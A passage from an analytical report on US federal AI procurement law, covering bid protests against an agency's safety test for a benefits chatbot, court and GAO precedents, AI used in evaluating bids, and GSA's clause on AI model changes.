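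NIST also opened a program in July 2026 in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on hidden data. It starts with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video for models that process images as well as text, and will add ordinary language tasks later. NIST warns that early results may not predict performance in other uses and that publishing them does not mean the government approves the models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

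The Center is small for the work others expect of it. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the Center has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had asked the Center's officials to report informally to a White House office, and some critics fear that political pressure could alter or suppress its findings. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the Center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

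Even a much larger Center would be unlikely to know when a particular benefit claim expires. The benefits agency will have to define harm and provide the graders itself, and it should reserve their time before it issues the solicitation. If the acceptance test takes two specialists 280 hours each, they will need seven full working weeks, but the draft term allows only 30 days. The agency must assign more graders, extend the deadline or accept a smaller test that good suppliers are more likely to fail.

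## Defending the requirement before offers are due

The benefits agency includes the draft 1% test in its solicitation. A company whose assistant gives harmful answers 2% of the time can try to improve it or skip the competition. It can also file a bid protest arguing that the agency doesn't need such a strict test.

### The deadline and the automatic pause

The company must challenge the requirement before initial offers are due. If the agency adds the term later by amending the solicitation, the company normally has until the next date for submitting offers. GAO applies these deadlines strictly, and in *Raven Advisory, LLC* (2026) it rejected a challenge to an amendment because it was late. The Court of Federal Claims follows a similar rule from a 2007 Federal Circuit decision about ferries to Alcatraz. A company that doesn't object to an obvious problem in a solicitation before bidding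 closes loses the right to raise it in that court.

These deadlines help an agency that sets a demanding safety requirement. An offeror can't wait to see whether it wins and then challenge the 1% limit as excessive, and the agency hears the objections while it can still easily change the wording.

Under the Competition in Contracting Act, a timely protest at GAO also bars the agency, once notified, from awarding the contract until GAO decides, which can take 100 days. The head of the agency's purchasing organization can override this pause, but only by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances do not allow the government to wait. The Federal Circuit has made overrides easier to challenge by holding, according to PubKGroup, that a company challenging one need not satisfy the usual four-factor test for an injunction.

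The rest of the purchase can continue during the pause. Oracle protested the terms of a Pentagon cloud purchase on August 8, 2018, and the Pentagon still collected offers on October 12, before GAO announced its decision in November (GAO, 2018). A protest at the Court of Federal Claims does not trigger an automatic pause, so a company that wants one must ask the judge for an injunction unless the government agrees to wait.

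Even a weak protest can therefore delay an agency by about three months. A program office with a launch date to meet may decide to accept 3% after all.

### What makes a requirement unduly restrictive

Agencies have wide discretion to decide what they need. But when a company protests that a requirement unduly restricts competition, the agency has to show that the requirement is reasonably necessary to meet its needs. GAO then checks whether the agency's explanation is rational and can "withstand logical scrutiny" (*Insight Technology Solutions, Inc*, 2022, a case the agency lost).

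Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted a contractor to run a call center for its student and exchange visitor program. In the solicitation, ICE first asked offerors for level 1 certification under CMMI, a system that rates how well a company manages its processes. On January 7, 2022, 12 days before the new deadline for offers, ICE raised the requirement to level 3. Of the 38 companies that had signed up to compete, 14 had said they were certified at that level.

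ICE explained that the call center's work was "constantly evolving," that the contractor would have to recommend improvements, and that level 3 companies were better at this. GAO accepted the explanation. Insight pointed out that the existing contract for nearly identical work required only level 1, but GAO judges each purchase on its own. Insight also argued that a different international certification should count, but it didn't show how that certification met ICE's specific needs, and GAO also rejected this argument.

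ICE lost because it required offerors to hold the certificate when they submitted their proposals. GAO generally bars agencies from demanding proof of a qualification before the qualification becomes relevant. ICE argued that it could not risk choosing a company that then failed to get certified, but GAO found nothing in the work that made the certificate matter before the contractor started answering calls. It recommended that ICE accept certificates at award or at the start of performance, reopen the competition and pay Insight's protest costs.

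GAO contrasted the case with an earlier purchase of computer equipment through resellers. The agency in that purchase could require a supply chain certificate with the proposal because some of the equipment might pass through an offeror's supply chain before the award. An agency therefore needs to justify the date by which offerors must meet a requirement separately from the level of the requirement.

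GAO can uphold a requirement even if a company cannot meet it on its own. The Army wanted cabinets that would connect to the Defense Department's network, so it required security authorization. Omnicell objected that it had been unable to find an agency to sponsor it for authorization. According to PubKGroup, GAO upheld the requirement because the cabinets had to connect to the network and could not without authorization. Since Omnicell could not meet a valid requirement, GAO also refused to consider its other complaints.

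GAO decisions excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 11.002 (a) (1)* give agencies extra discretion when a purchase concerns national defense or human safety. The benefits agency might invoke human safety, since people who lose benefits can lose their housing or medical care. But the link is less direct than for an aircraft part, and the agency would be unwise to depend on it.

### The entry requirement in the Pentagon's cloud purchase

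Oracle protested the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) purchase, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon wanted one company to supply cloud computing to the whole department. It required companies to pass several "gates" before it would evaluate the rest of their proposals. Gate 1.2 required at least three existing data centers in the United States, each at least 150 miles from the others. Certain services at those centers had to hold "Moderate" authorization from FedRAMP, the government's program for assessing the security of cloud products, by the time proposals were due. Oracle's services did not have that authorization by the deadline.

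Oracle told GAO that the Pentagon had no legitimate need for the authorization and could check it after award. The Pentagon answered that the winner would soon have to meet much stricter security standards. An official later testified that FedRAMP Moderate covers 325 requirements and that the next level adds about 145. A company that had not reached the lower level was therefore a risky choice for the higher one. In its November 2018 decision, GAO found the Pentagon's reasoning a reasonable basis for requiring the authorization early, and noted that the Pentagon had even more discretion because the requirement concerned national security.

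The Pentagon's market research also helped it defend another gate, which required an online marketplace for other companies' software. Oracle said most cloud vendors did not typically offer one, but the Pentagon produced Oracle's own reply to an earlier request for information, in which the company had advertised a marketplace with more than 4,000 apps and services.

Oracle sued in December 2018. The Pentagon excluded it from the competition while the case was pending, and the Court of Federal Claims (2019) ruled against it the following July. Yet the court agreed with Oracle on one important point. A statute generally prohibits very large contracts of this type with a single company, and the Pentagon had relied on an exception for contracts that set fixed prices for specific tasks. The JEDI contract let the supplier add new services later, at prices not yet set, so the exception did not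 apply. (A large AI contract that lets the supplier add future models could have the same problem.)

Oracle still lost, because a protester must also show that the error harmed its chances. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* (2020), the Federal Circuit agreed that the Pentagon would have kept Gate 1.2 even if it had hired several companies. The main evidence was a memorandum in which Tim Van Name, deputy director of the Defense Digital Service, wrote that FedRAMP Moderate was the department's minimum for storing even its least sensitive information. Dividing the work among several clouds would have increased the security concerns. Oracle could not pass the gate, so it had no substantial chance of winning under either arrangement.

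Oracle argued that the gate requirement exceeded the Pentagon's needs, but the judges were reluctant to second-guess the department on that. Oracle also argued that the Pentagon knew only Amazon and Microsoft could pass. The judges replied that a competition is still "full and open" if every responsible company may submit a proposal, even if the agency expects few to qualify.

Oracle's other argument, which matters most for AI testing, concerned a defense statute that requires an agency to justify any "qualification requirement" in writing before imposing it. A similar statute covers civilian agencies. The defense statute defines the term as testing or another quality demonstration that an offeror must complete before award. Read literally, this would cover any test of an AI system before award, but the Federal Circuit limited it to requirements extraneous to the particular purchase, such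 as a list of approved manufacturers. The court compared Gate 1.2 to requiring an emergency airline to have enough certified pilots when it makes its offer, to show that it can start work on the first day.

Oracle had obtained FedRAMP Moderate authorization by the time of the appeal, but the judges considered only its status when it protested. A valid security requirement had thus protected the Pentagon from the consequences of breaking a different law. That protection makes such requirements valuable to agencies and gives competitors a reason to be suspicious of them. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 after further litigation over the award to Microsoft, and later hired four companies, including Oracle, for the replacement.

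### The shortage of decisions about AI

Few published decisions concern requirements for AI products. In 2025 Ask Sage, a company that sells AI tools to the government, protested GSA's agreements to offer agencies OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for $1. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said the commercial versions being offered had not gone through FedRAMP or met the Defense Department's security requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025).

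GAO never ruled on whether the products needed those approvals. GSA had added the products by modifying a Schedule contract held by the reseller Carahsoft, and GAO treats modifications as contract administration, which it does not review. Ask Sage also argued that the changes went beyond the contract's scope. But GAO considered Ask Sage a supplier to the contractor, not a potential bidder, because it sold its own products through the same contract, as Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports.

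GAO has also rejected an AI company's protest against a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention order that required Palantir's software, according to Law360's *GAO Says AI Firm Can't Protest CDC's Need For Rival Platform*. Other disputes concern AI that agencies use to judge offers. In one, a losing company says the Army relied on a tool that hallucinated weaknesses in its bid for a roughly $450 million contract (Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026)). The benefits agency would have to rely on cases about call centers and cloud security to defend its 1% limit.

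### Percipient.ai and the right to protest

The most important recent decision on who can protest does involve AI, though not AI safety. In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked for offers on SAFFIRE, a program to improve how it handles visual intelligence. The winner would build a repository for the data and supply computer vision, AI that extracts information from images. Percipient.ai sold a computer vision platform called Mirage but could not build the repository, so it did not bid. The agency hired the contractor CACI in January 2021.

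Percipient then asked the agency to consider Mirage. The agency referred Percipient to CACI, which watched a demonstration but did not follow up. The agency later agreed to evaluate Mirage but, according to Percipient, tested it only as a machine learning platform and not as the analytical tool that SAFFIRE needed. Percipient sued in January 2023, relying on the statutory preference for commercial products that Palantir had successfully invoked against the Army. That preference also applies to purchases that contractors make on an agency's behalf.

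The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case because of the limits on protests over task orders. In June 2024 a Federal Circuit panel reversed 2–1. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai* explains that, in the panel's view, Percipient was challenging the agency's failure to follow the preference after the award, not the issuing of a task order, and had a right to bring that claim. For a few months, makers of commercial software could hope to challenge decisions made under contracts they had never bid on. Wiley's *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc* (2025) reports that the full court vacated the panel's ruling in November 2024.

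The full Federal Circuit ruled against Percipient by seven votes to four in *percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* on August 28, 2025. The statute lets an "interested party" object to a solicitation, to an award, or to "any alleged violation of statute or regulation in connection with a procurement". Percipient argued that companies other than bidders must be able to bring the last kind of objection. Judge Hughes wrote for the majority that "interested party" has the same meaning for all three. Congress had taken the term from earlier procurement laws, which defined it to cover only actual or prospective bidders. It had also considered extending those laws to subcontractors and decided against it.

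Judge Stoll, who had written the panel's opinion, dissented. She argued that whether a party is "interested" depends on what it is interested in. Only a bidder has a direct stake in an award, but a company such as Percipient has a direct stake in whether the agency obeys the preference for commercial products. The earlier definition covered only disputes about contracts and solicitations, so in her view Congress had no definition to borrow for other violations. She warned that the ruling effectively ended judicial review of the kind of violation Percipient alleged.

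The majority suggested that a company in Percipient's position could bid jointly with others or leave the protest to a prime contractor. Govini told the Supreme Court that this reverses the law's preference for commercial products, which is supposed to make agencies use what commercial firms already sell, not push those firms to bid for work they never intended to do. It also warned that agencies could avoid scrutiny by placing smaller purchases inside large contracts and letting the prime contractor choose the products. Palantir, a group of members of Congress and others filed their own briefs. On January 12, 2026, the justices declined to hear the case, according to the docket for *Percipient.ai, Inc., Petitioner v. United States, et al* (2025), No. 25-428.

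The ruling limits who can defend safety inside a larger contract. Suppose a small company sells software that checks an assistant's answers against benefits rules. The benefits agency hires an integrator to build the whole assistant, and the integrator writes its own, worse checker. The small company cannot protest, even if the integrator ignored the preference for commercial products. To protest, it would have had to join a bid at the start.

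### Too strict, but never too lax

A company that does bid can protest a requirement for being too strict, but generally not for being too weak. GAO explained why in *Appian Corporation* (2020). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted case-management software, and at first required every component to have two federal security certifications when companies submitted their quotes. It chose immixTechnology, which quoted $79.7 million, over Appian, which quoted $47.1 million but failed a technical assessment. Appian protested, and in response the IRS reviewed its requirements and relaxed both certification rules.

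Appian protested again, saying the IRS had changed the rules because immixTechnology could not meet them. The IRS had a plausible explanation: the software would run in the agency's own certified environment and could not get one of the certifications until the IRS installed it there. GAO dismissed the complaint without needing to decide who was right, because its role is to protect full and open competition, not a protester's interest in "more restrictive specifications".

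There is a good argument for this rule. Appian noted that under the original requirements it would have been the only company left in the competition. If competitors could demand stricter requirements, incumbents would use safety standards to exclude newcomers, and GAO would have to work out which demands were sincere. GAO would also have to decide how much safety each agency needs, and it has little expertise in that.

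But the rule means that agencies face legal pressure only to loosen requirements. If the benefits agency sets the limit at 1%, any company that wants to compete can make it justify the figure. If it sets no limit, a company with a better assistant cannot ask GAO to add one, and neither claimants nor safety organizations can protest at all. An official who wants to avoid a protest can leave the term out. A competitor would have a stronger case if a statute or regulation required the term, but M-25-22 is neither.

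In 1956 the Court of Claims noted that most procurement statutes were then understood to benefit the public, so losing bidders could not sue over violations. It nevertheless allowed one bidder to sue, reasoning that the government had implicitly promised to consider its bid honestly. Bidders' rights grew from there, but the public never gained a matching right to protest. The *Percipient* majority left open whether subcontractors could sue in federal district court under general administrative law, but it acknowledged a powerful argument that they cannot, because Congress wanted all bid protests in one court. Claimants who wanted a stricter solicitation would probably meet the same objection.

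### Defending the 1% limit

A protester would probably start by asking why software must meet a 1% limit on harmful answers if the agency's own benefits specialists give them 3% of the time. The agency might answer that specialists make varied mistakes, while an assistant that has a rule wrong may repeat the error to everyone who asks. It might add that at 100,000 answers a month, a 2% rate would mean 1,000 more harmful answers than a 1% rate. But to make this argument well, the agency needs to have measured its staff's error rate, and if that rate is very high, the agency might conclude that 2% would already be a large improvement.

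A less obvious weakness of the draft test is that a company could argue it is much stricter than the 1% limit the agency says it needs. The test allows 10 harmful answers out of 1,693, which is 0.59%. An assistant that gave 16 would fail, even though its measured rate would be 0.95%.

The agency can answer that the margin guards against lucky results and the retest protects good suppliers. With the retest, an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% has about a 95% chance of passing (1 − 0.23²), up from 77%, even if the supplier changes nothing. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% also becomes more likely to pass, with its chance rising from 5% to almost 10%. The agency should record that it accepted this extra risk to avoid rejecting good products.

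| Likely objection | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The agency does not need 1% | An estimate of how many claimants would lose money at 1%, 2% and 4%, based on past errors and appeals |
| Agency staff make more mistakes | A sample of staff answers graded under the same definition of harm, with reasons for expecting more from the software |
| No product can meet the limit | Results from trials of commercial assistants, and suppliers' written replies about their error rates |
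| The test rejects assistants that meet the limit | The calculation of both risks, and the staff hours that a larger test would take |
| "Harmful" depends on who is grading | Results of the trial grading round, including how often specialists disagreed and how the agency changed the definition |
| The test comes too early | For any test before award, evidence of how long suppliers need to correct a failing assistant |

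Officials should write these records before they issue the solicitation. GAO will consider explanations an agency gives during the protest, as it did for ICE, but ICE had also published its reasons three days after raising the certification level. Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time. The Federal Circuit made an exception in Oracle's case because the existing record showed that the Pentagon would have kept the gate.

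The draft term avoids the problem that lost ICE its case, since the test takes place after delivery. The agency may still want to screen out products with little chance of passing before it signs a contract. It could ask each offeror to run its assistant on 299 sample questions and reject any that gave more than 15 harmful answers, or about 5%. That would be a lower hurdle than the final test, much as FedRAMP Moderate was for JEDI, and the agency could defend it with evidence that suppliers rarely get from 5% to below 1% in the time available. The screening test would also use the agency's own questions about its benefits, so it should count as part of this purchase rather than as an extraneous qualification requirement. A rule that offerors must already hold a general AI safety certificate would be harder to defend, because the agency would have to explain what the certificate shows about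 answers to benefits questions.

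## Judging offers and defending the award

The agency must compare the offers for the benefits assistant in the way it described in its solicitation. A losing company can protest that the evaluators misread its offer or the winner's, or that they did not keep records that support their conclusions.

### Pass/fail, scored or promised

An agency can make a safety requirement a condition every offer must meet, a factor it uses to score offers, or a promise the winner must keep after award.

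Under a pass/fail condition, the agency rejects any offer that falls short, however cheap it is. If the agency then buys the cheapest acceptable offer, an offeror gains nothing by being safer than the minimum. A clear condition is easy to defend if a company that fails it challenges the decision. The Navy turned down Aery Aviation's bid to simulate airborne threats because its aircraft could not carry a required under-wing device. The Court of Federal Claims upheld that decision, letting a rival proceed with the $187 million contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Aery's Threat Simulation Bid Fell Short of Navy Requirements* (2025). But the agency must also apply the condition to the company it prefers.

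Scoring gives the agency more discretion. In a "tradeoff" purchase, it can pay more for a better offer if it explains why the advantage is worth the extra cost. GAO does not rescore offers, and a protester that only disagrees with the evaluators' judgment loses. However, evaluators usually support their scores with a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a competitor can challenge each item.

A promise to meet the 1% limit after delivery carries the least risk of a protest, because every offeror makes the same promise and the evaluators have little to compare. A competitor would have a good argument only if the winner's offer contradicted the promise. That could easily happen with AI, because a supplier might accept the limit but attach standard terms that disclaim all responsibility for accuracy.

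### How often protests succeed

GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal year 2025, 6% fewer than the year before. All but 71 were protests, and the rest were cost claims and requests for reconsideration. Protesters won 14% of merits decisions, most commonly because the agency's technical evaluation, cost or price evaluation, or rejection of a proposal was unreasonable. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) notes that unreasonable rejection was new to the list of most common reasons. An agency that uses a pass/fail safety test should expect any company it excludes to make that complaint.

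The 14% figure understates the effect of protests because it covers only those GAO decided on the merits, which were fewer than a quarter of the 1,676 it closed that year. Agencies tend to take corrective action when they expect to lose, so most protests that reach a decision are ones the agency expected to win. GAO's "effectiveness rate", which includes both sustained protests and those that led to voluntary corrective action, was 52% in 2025, or roughly 870 protests. Between 2021 and 2025 the sustain rate ranged from 13% to 31%, while the effectiveness rate stayed between 48% and 57%.

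The effectiveness rate overstates protesters' success in a different way. An agency that re-evaluates the offers may choose the same company again, in which case the protester gains only a delay.

The delay can also exceed GAO's usual 100 days. During the government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, GAO stopped work on protests for 43 days and extended the deadlines in pending cases by up to that long.

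### Findings that the record does not support

The Defense Intelligence Agency lost a protest in January 2026 because its evaluators' findings did not match what the offerors had told them. The agency wanted a contractor to provide intelligence analysis for US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East. It planned to choose the offer with the best technical evaluation, as long as the price was fair. Nine companies competed, and the agency audio-recorded their oral presentations. It chose General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) at $815 million. SOS International and Amentum, the existing contractor, both protested. SOS International had the same overall rating as GDIT and a price $8 million lower, and Amentum's price was $790 million.

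The evaluators had one complaint about SOS International and none about GDIT. They believed that SOS International, when asked about video systems, had cited a network that the military had shut down more than eight years earlier. GAO's lawyers listened to the answer, which lasted less than five minutes, and heard no mention of that network (*Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC*, 2026). SOS International had named a network from the same family once, in answer to another question, and GDIT argued that this justified the complaint. GAO disagreed, partly because the contracting agency had never relied on that answer.

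The evaluators also faulted Amentum for not mentioning plans to "upskill" the existing workforce, and praised GDIT for its plans to do so. The recording showed that Amentum had used that word. Both companies had described comprehensive training programs, and GAO could not tell whether the different findings reflected real differences between the offers or a stricter reading of Amentum's. It sustained both protests and recommended that the agency reevaluate the offers, document its reasons and end GDIT's order if another company won.

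Amentum argued that upskilling was an unstated criterion, and lost. Evaluators can consider unlisted matters that are logically part of the listed criteria, and this solicitation had asked about training, hiring and the transition from the existing contractor. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency that says it will score accuracy could probably mark down an answer that omits an important exception to a rule, but it would have more trouble defending a lower score for slow replies.

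To overturn an award, a protester must show both that the agency made an error and that the error may have affected the result. In 2025 the Court of Federal Claims agreed that the Department of Energy had applied unstated criteria in choosing a company to run the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, but left the $128 million award in place, according to Pillsbury. Agencies can also correct unequal treatment themselves. The Defense Logistics Agency realized that it had wrongly given two software companies different technical ratings, withdrew its first choice and selected the other company's $130 million offer. The court upheld the change because the agency had explained both the mistake and the correction, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOD Agency Correctly Addressed Disparity Before Software Award* (2026).

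### Waiving a requirement for the winner

A competitor has a particularly strong case when the agency announces a mandatory requirement and then excuses the winner from it. The Air Force did this when it bought iGov's satellite terminals without the certification it had required. It later acknowledged that, of the four companies that made offers, only ATP had a terminal that was certified on time. If the Air Force had re-evaluated the offers under its own rule, as GAO recommended, ATP would probably have won.

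ATP's experience also shows how quickly a competitor has to act. Work on the contract would have stopped automatically if ATP had protested within five days of its debriefing, in which the agency explained its decision, but ATP missed that deadline. The Air Force waited more than a month after GAO's decision before asking for a different remedy. It had offered to pay ATP's costs of preparing its proposal but withdrew the offer, so GAO asked Congress to pass a private bill ordering the payment.

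An agency that no longer wants a requirement can change the solicitation instead of ignoring it. The Army removed an outdated rule that offerors stay continuously registered in the government's database of suppliers, and that change kept its chosen contractor eligible. A judge upheld the change as promoting competition, according to Law360's *Judge Denies Protest Of Updated SAM Registration Rule*. An agency could relax a safety requirement in the same way. GAO's recommendation in ATP's case would at least have let every company revise its offer after the change.

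Until the contract is awarded, a losing competitor can therefore make an agency either apply its safety requirement or change it openly. Suppose the benefits agency uses the screening test proposed earlier, which allows at most 15 harmful answers to 299 questions. The agency's preferred bidder gives 17, but officials accept it because its engineers promise a fix. A rival that gave 12 can protest, and GAO only needs to compare the 17 harmful answers with the limit of 15.

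The rival loses that power once the contract is under way because GAO does not review contract administration, so no competitor can insist that the winner pass the full acceptance test. Competitors can enforce the screening test, although its cutoff is only about 5%.

### The White Sands case and AI in evaluations

Agencies have begun to use AI to help judge offers, which could make the reasons for an award harder to check. TRAX International raised this problem after losing a bid for a contract to support testing at the Army's White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX offered a price of $420 million, but the Army chose the existing contractor, Southwest Range Services, at $449 million because it judged that Southwest Range's technical proposal was worth the extra $29.4 million.

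The evaluators had assigned TRAX's proposal a weakness for planning to mirror the range's organizational structure when reassigning existing staff. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded that the weakness was a mistake. GAO nevertheless denied the protest in May (*TRAX International Corporation*, 2026) because the official who chose the winner had listed the weakness but had not relied on it when explaining why Southwest Range's proposal was better. SOS International had won its protest over a similar error because the selection official in that case had cited the mistaken finding as a reason for lower confidence in the company.

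GAO's decision does not mention AI. In late July, TRAX asked the Court of Federal Claims to order a new evaluation, alleging that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked, Washington Technology reported. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, the Army said the selection official did not use AI, but TRAX says the Army refused to say whether the board did. The suit appears to still be pending. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists Southwest Range's contract as awarded in July.

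Nobody has established that AI caused the Army's mistake. Evaluators at the Defense Intelligence Agency also attributed a statement to SOS International that it had not made, and neither protester in that case blamed AI. In both cases, the protester could expose the error because the original proposal or recording still existed.

A reviewer will find it harder to detect that an AI tool overlooked a strength, or that evaluators adopted its list of strengths without reading the offers, because the reviewer would need to see what the tool produced and what the evaluators did with it. US Special Operations Command told companies in one solicitation that it might use AI to summarize proposals, check compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. It promised that government staff would make all final judgments, but disclosed that the tool's output "is not saved". Burr & Forman's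 *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* asks how a losing company could challenge such an evaluation. The contractor Salient CRGT told GAO that an agency had relied on AI instead of human evaluators, then abandoned the claim, seemingly because it lacked the information to prove the allegation.

No federal acquisition rule specifically governs the use of AI in evaluating offers. Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, argues that agencies will have to prove that a person "meaningfully reviewed" the AI's output, and that an award will look arbitrary if they did not document the review. No court has yet ruled on this question in the TRAX case, but an agency can prepare for such a ruling with little effort by saving the output.

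### Scoring and recording the assistant's tests

The benefits agency can combine the three methods. It can use the screening test to reject weak products, score the results of those that pass, and have the vendor promise to meet the 1% limit, which the agency will test after delivery. The solicitation should explain all of this and define a harmful answer.

A test of 299 questions is too small to justify ranking the offers by their exact error counts. If two equally good assistants gave nine harmful answers between them, all to different questions, the split would be six to three or more uneven about half the time. If they gave 15, a split of 12 to three or more uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Grouping the offers into broad bands is easier to defend. The table shows the chance that an assistant falls into each band, depending on its true rate of harmful answers.

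| Harmful answers out of 299 | Result | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Strength | 98% | 82% | 29% | Under 1% |
| 5–15 | Acceptable | 2% | 18% | 71% | 57% |
| 16 or more | Rejected | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 43% |

Assistants with nearly equal counts can still fall into different rating bands. An assistant that gives four harmful answers is not meaningfully better than one that gives five, so the selection official should check the counts behind the ratings before paying extra for a strength. The official should justify the extra price mainly by the lower risk that the delivered assistant will fail the acceptance test and the agency will have to start again, since that test will hold every winner to the same limit.

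To treat offerors equally, the agency should give every assistant the same questions, approved documents and number of attempts. The graders should not know which company produced which answer. Amentum complained that evaluators had read its offer more strictly than GDIT's, which is hard to do when graders cannot identify the companies.

For each answer, the agency should save the question, the full reply, the version and settings of the assistant, both specialists' grades, and the benefits rule they relied on. If a third specialist settled a disagreement, the file should include the reason. If the agency used a language model to screen the answers, it should also keep the model's instructions and output and note who checked them. In a protest, the other side's lawyers may see much of this file under a protective order, which bars them from sharing it with their clients.

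The agency should grade most carefully near the cutoff, where a single disputed answer can exclude a company. If it rechecks the grades of an assistant that gave 16 harmful answers, it should also recheck the grades of one that gave 15.

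## Keeping control as the model changes: the GSA clause

The benefits assistant could pass its acceptance test in March and be running on a different model by December. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives a recent example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which gave customers still using it 61 days to move to a successor. A federal contract can run for five years, so the benefits agency should expect to go through several models.

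The assistant can also change while the model's name stays the same, for instance if the developer adjusts its safety filters or the integrator replaces the approved documents. Some systems send each question to one of several models, and the supplier can save money by sending more questions to the cheapest.

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is the government's most detailed attempt to use a contract to deal with changes to a model. It mainly protects the data that agencies put into language models and get out of them, but a smaller part covers safety.

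### Three versions in seven months

GSA released the first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, and planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in an update called Refresh 31. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contracting officers to insert the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* notes that the draft also covered AI that a contractor merely used while doing the work. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA then extended the comment period and postponed the clause to Refresh 32. However, GSA planned that update without the clause too.

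A much narrower draft followed on June 17. GSA held a listening session in July, received more than 75 comments over the summer, and issued the final clause in late September as class deviation RGO-2026-01. It took effect on October 19.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI sold to the government or used by a contractor in its work | Language models that process government data, unless embedded in common products or "incidental" to the purchase | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data; contractors' internal tools are generally exempt |
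| License for "any lawful" government purpose | Yes | Dropped | No reported return |
| Unbiased-AI wording | Bans ideological dogma and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example | Bans ideological dogma in general and lists ways a supplier might introduce it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity; documents on the unbiased-AI principles on request |
| Testing | Government benchmarks for bias, truthfulness and safety | Unannounced automated assessments, with methods disclosed only if the government acts on the results | Automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors |
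| Suspension | Suspension or termination for cause | Until the supplier fixes the problem | "At any time" |
| Flowdown | Prime contractor answers for its AI provider | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Liability for decommissioning | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Precedence over commercial terms | Yes | Yes, under an order of precedence | Yes, including over terms accepted by clicking |

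The March license would have let the government use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract, as the law firm Venable (2026) notes. Similar wording was at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists GSA's retreat from this license among contractors' main gains in June. Without the license, a supplier's ban on certain uses does not automatically conflict with the clause.

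The precedence rule still matters for safety terms. If a developer's standard terms prohibit customers from benchmarking its model, the government's right to run assessments overrides that prohibition in any contract with the clause.

### Which contracts contain it

According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It therefore covers the benefits assistant. It also covers document and productivity tools, so an agency that gets Copilot as a software upgrade may gain testing rights that its license doesn't provide. The clause does not apply if the product's language model is neither required, nor accessed by the government, nor used to process government data. The unrequested chatbot in GSA's maintenance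 software might therefore be exempt if nobody used it.

The clause is part of a set of deviations for GSA's own contracting staff, so it does not automatically enter every federal contract. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires those staff to use the new text in solicitations issued from the effective date, and lets them decide whether to change existing contracts. If the benefits agency runs its own negotiated competition, it has to write its own version of the clause and find authority for any terms that private customers do not get.

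GSA planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts through Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, 2026. A refresh changes the terms for new contracts, but existing contractors have to accept the changes through a mass modification. According to GSA, a vendor that has not accepted one modification before the next refresh receives both sets of changes together. Two companies selling the same model through the Schedule can therefore have different terms for a while. The benefits agency should check that the seller's contract contains the clause before ordering.

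Don Acquisition's lawsuit over GSA's use of deviations in the Schedule began before GSA adopted the AI clause. If the company wins, other suppliers could use the ruling against the clause. GSA would have a better defense for this clause than for most deviations, because it published a draft in the Federal Register 124 days before the clause took effect, more than the 60 days the statute requires. However, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) described that publication as a way to gather feedback before a deviation or rulemaking. GSA then changed the text substantially, so a challenger could argue that nobody had a chance to comment on the version suppliers must follow.

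### Notice after a harmful change

A contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a "material change that materially increases" bias, reduces safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or worsens the model's performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

The notice usually comes too late to prevent harm. The benefits assistant gives about 23,000 answers a week. If an update raised the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 3%, claimants could receive about 460 more harmful answers in the seven days the contractor has to report the problem. The real number would be higher, because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem. A contractor that installs updates without testing them may not identify it, so the deadline gives contractors a reason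 not to test.

The agency can detect the effects of a change by grading live answers. If 3% of answers were harmful, a quarterly check of 2,000 would find about 60, well above the 29 needed to show that the true rate is over 1%. If 1.5% were harmful, the check would find at least 29 only about 60% of the time. Even a clear result would not prove that the notice was late, because the agency would still need the contractor's test results or emails to show when the contractor knew.

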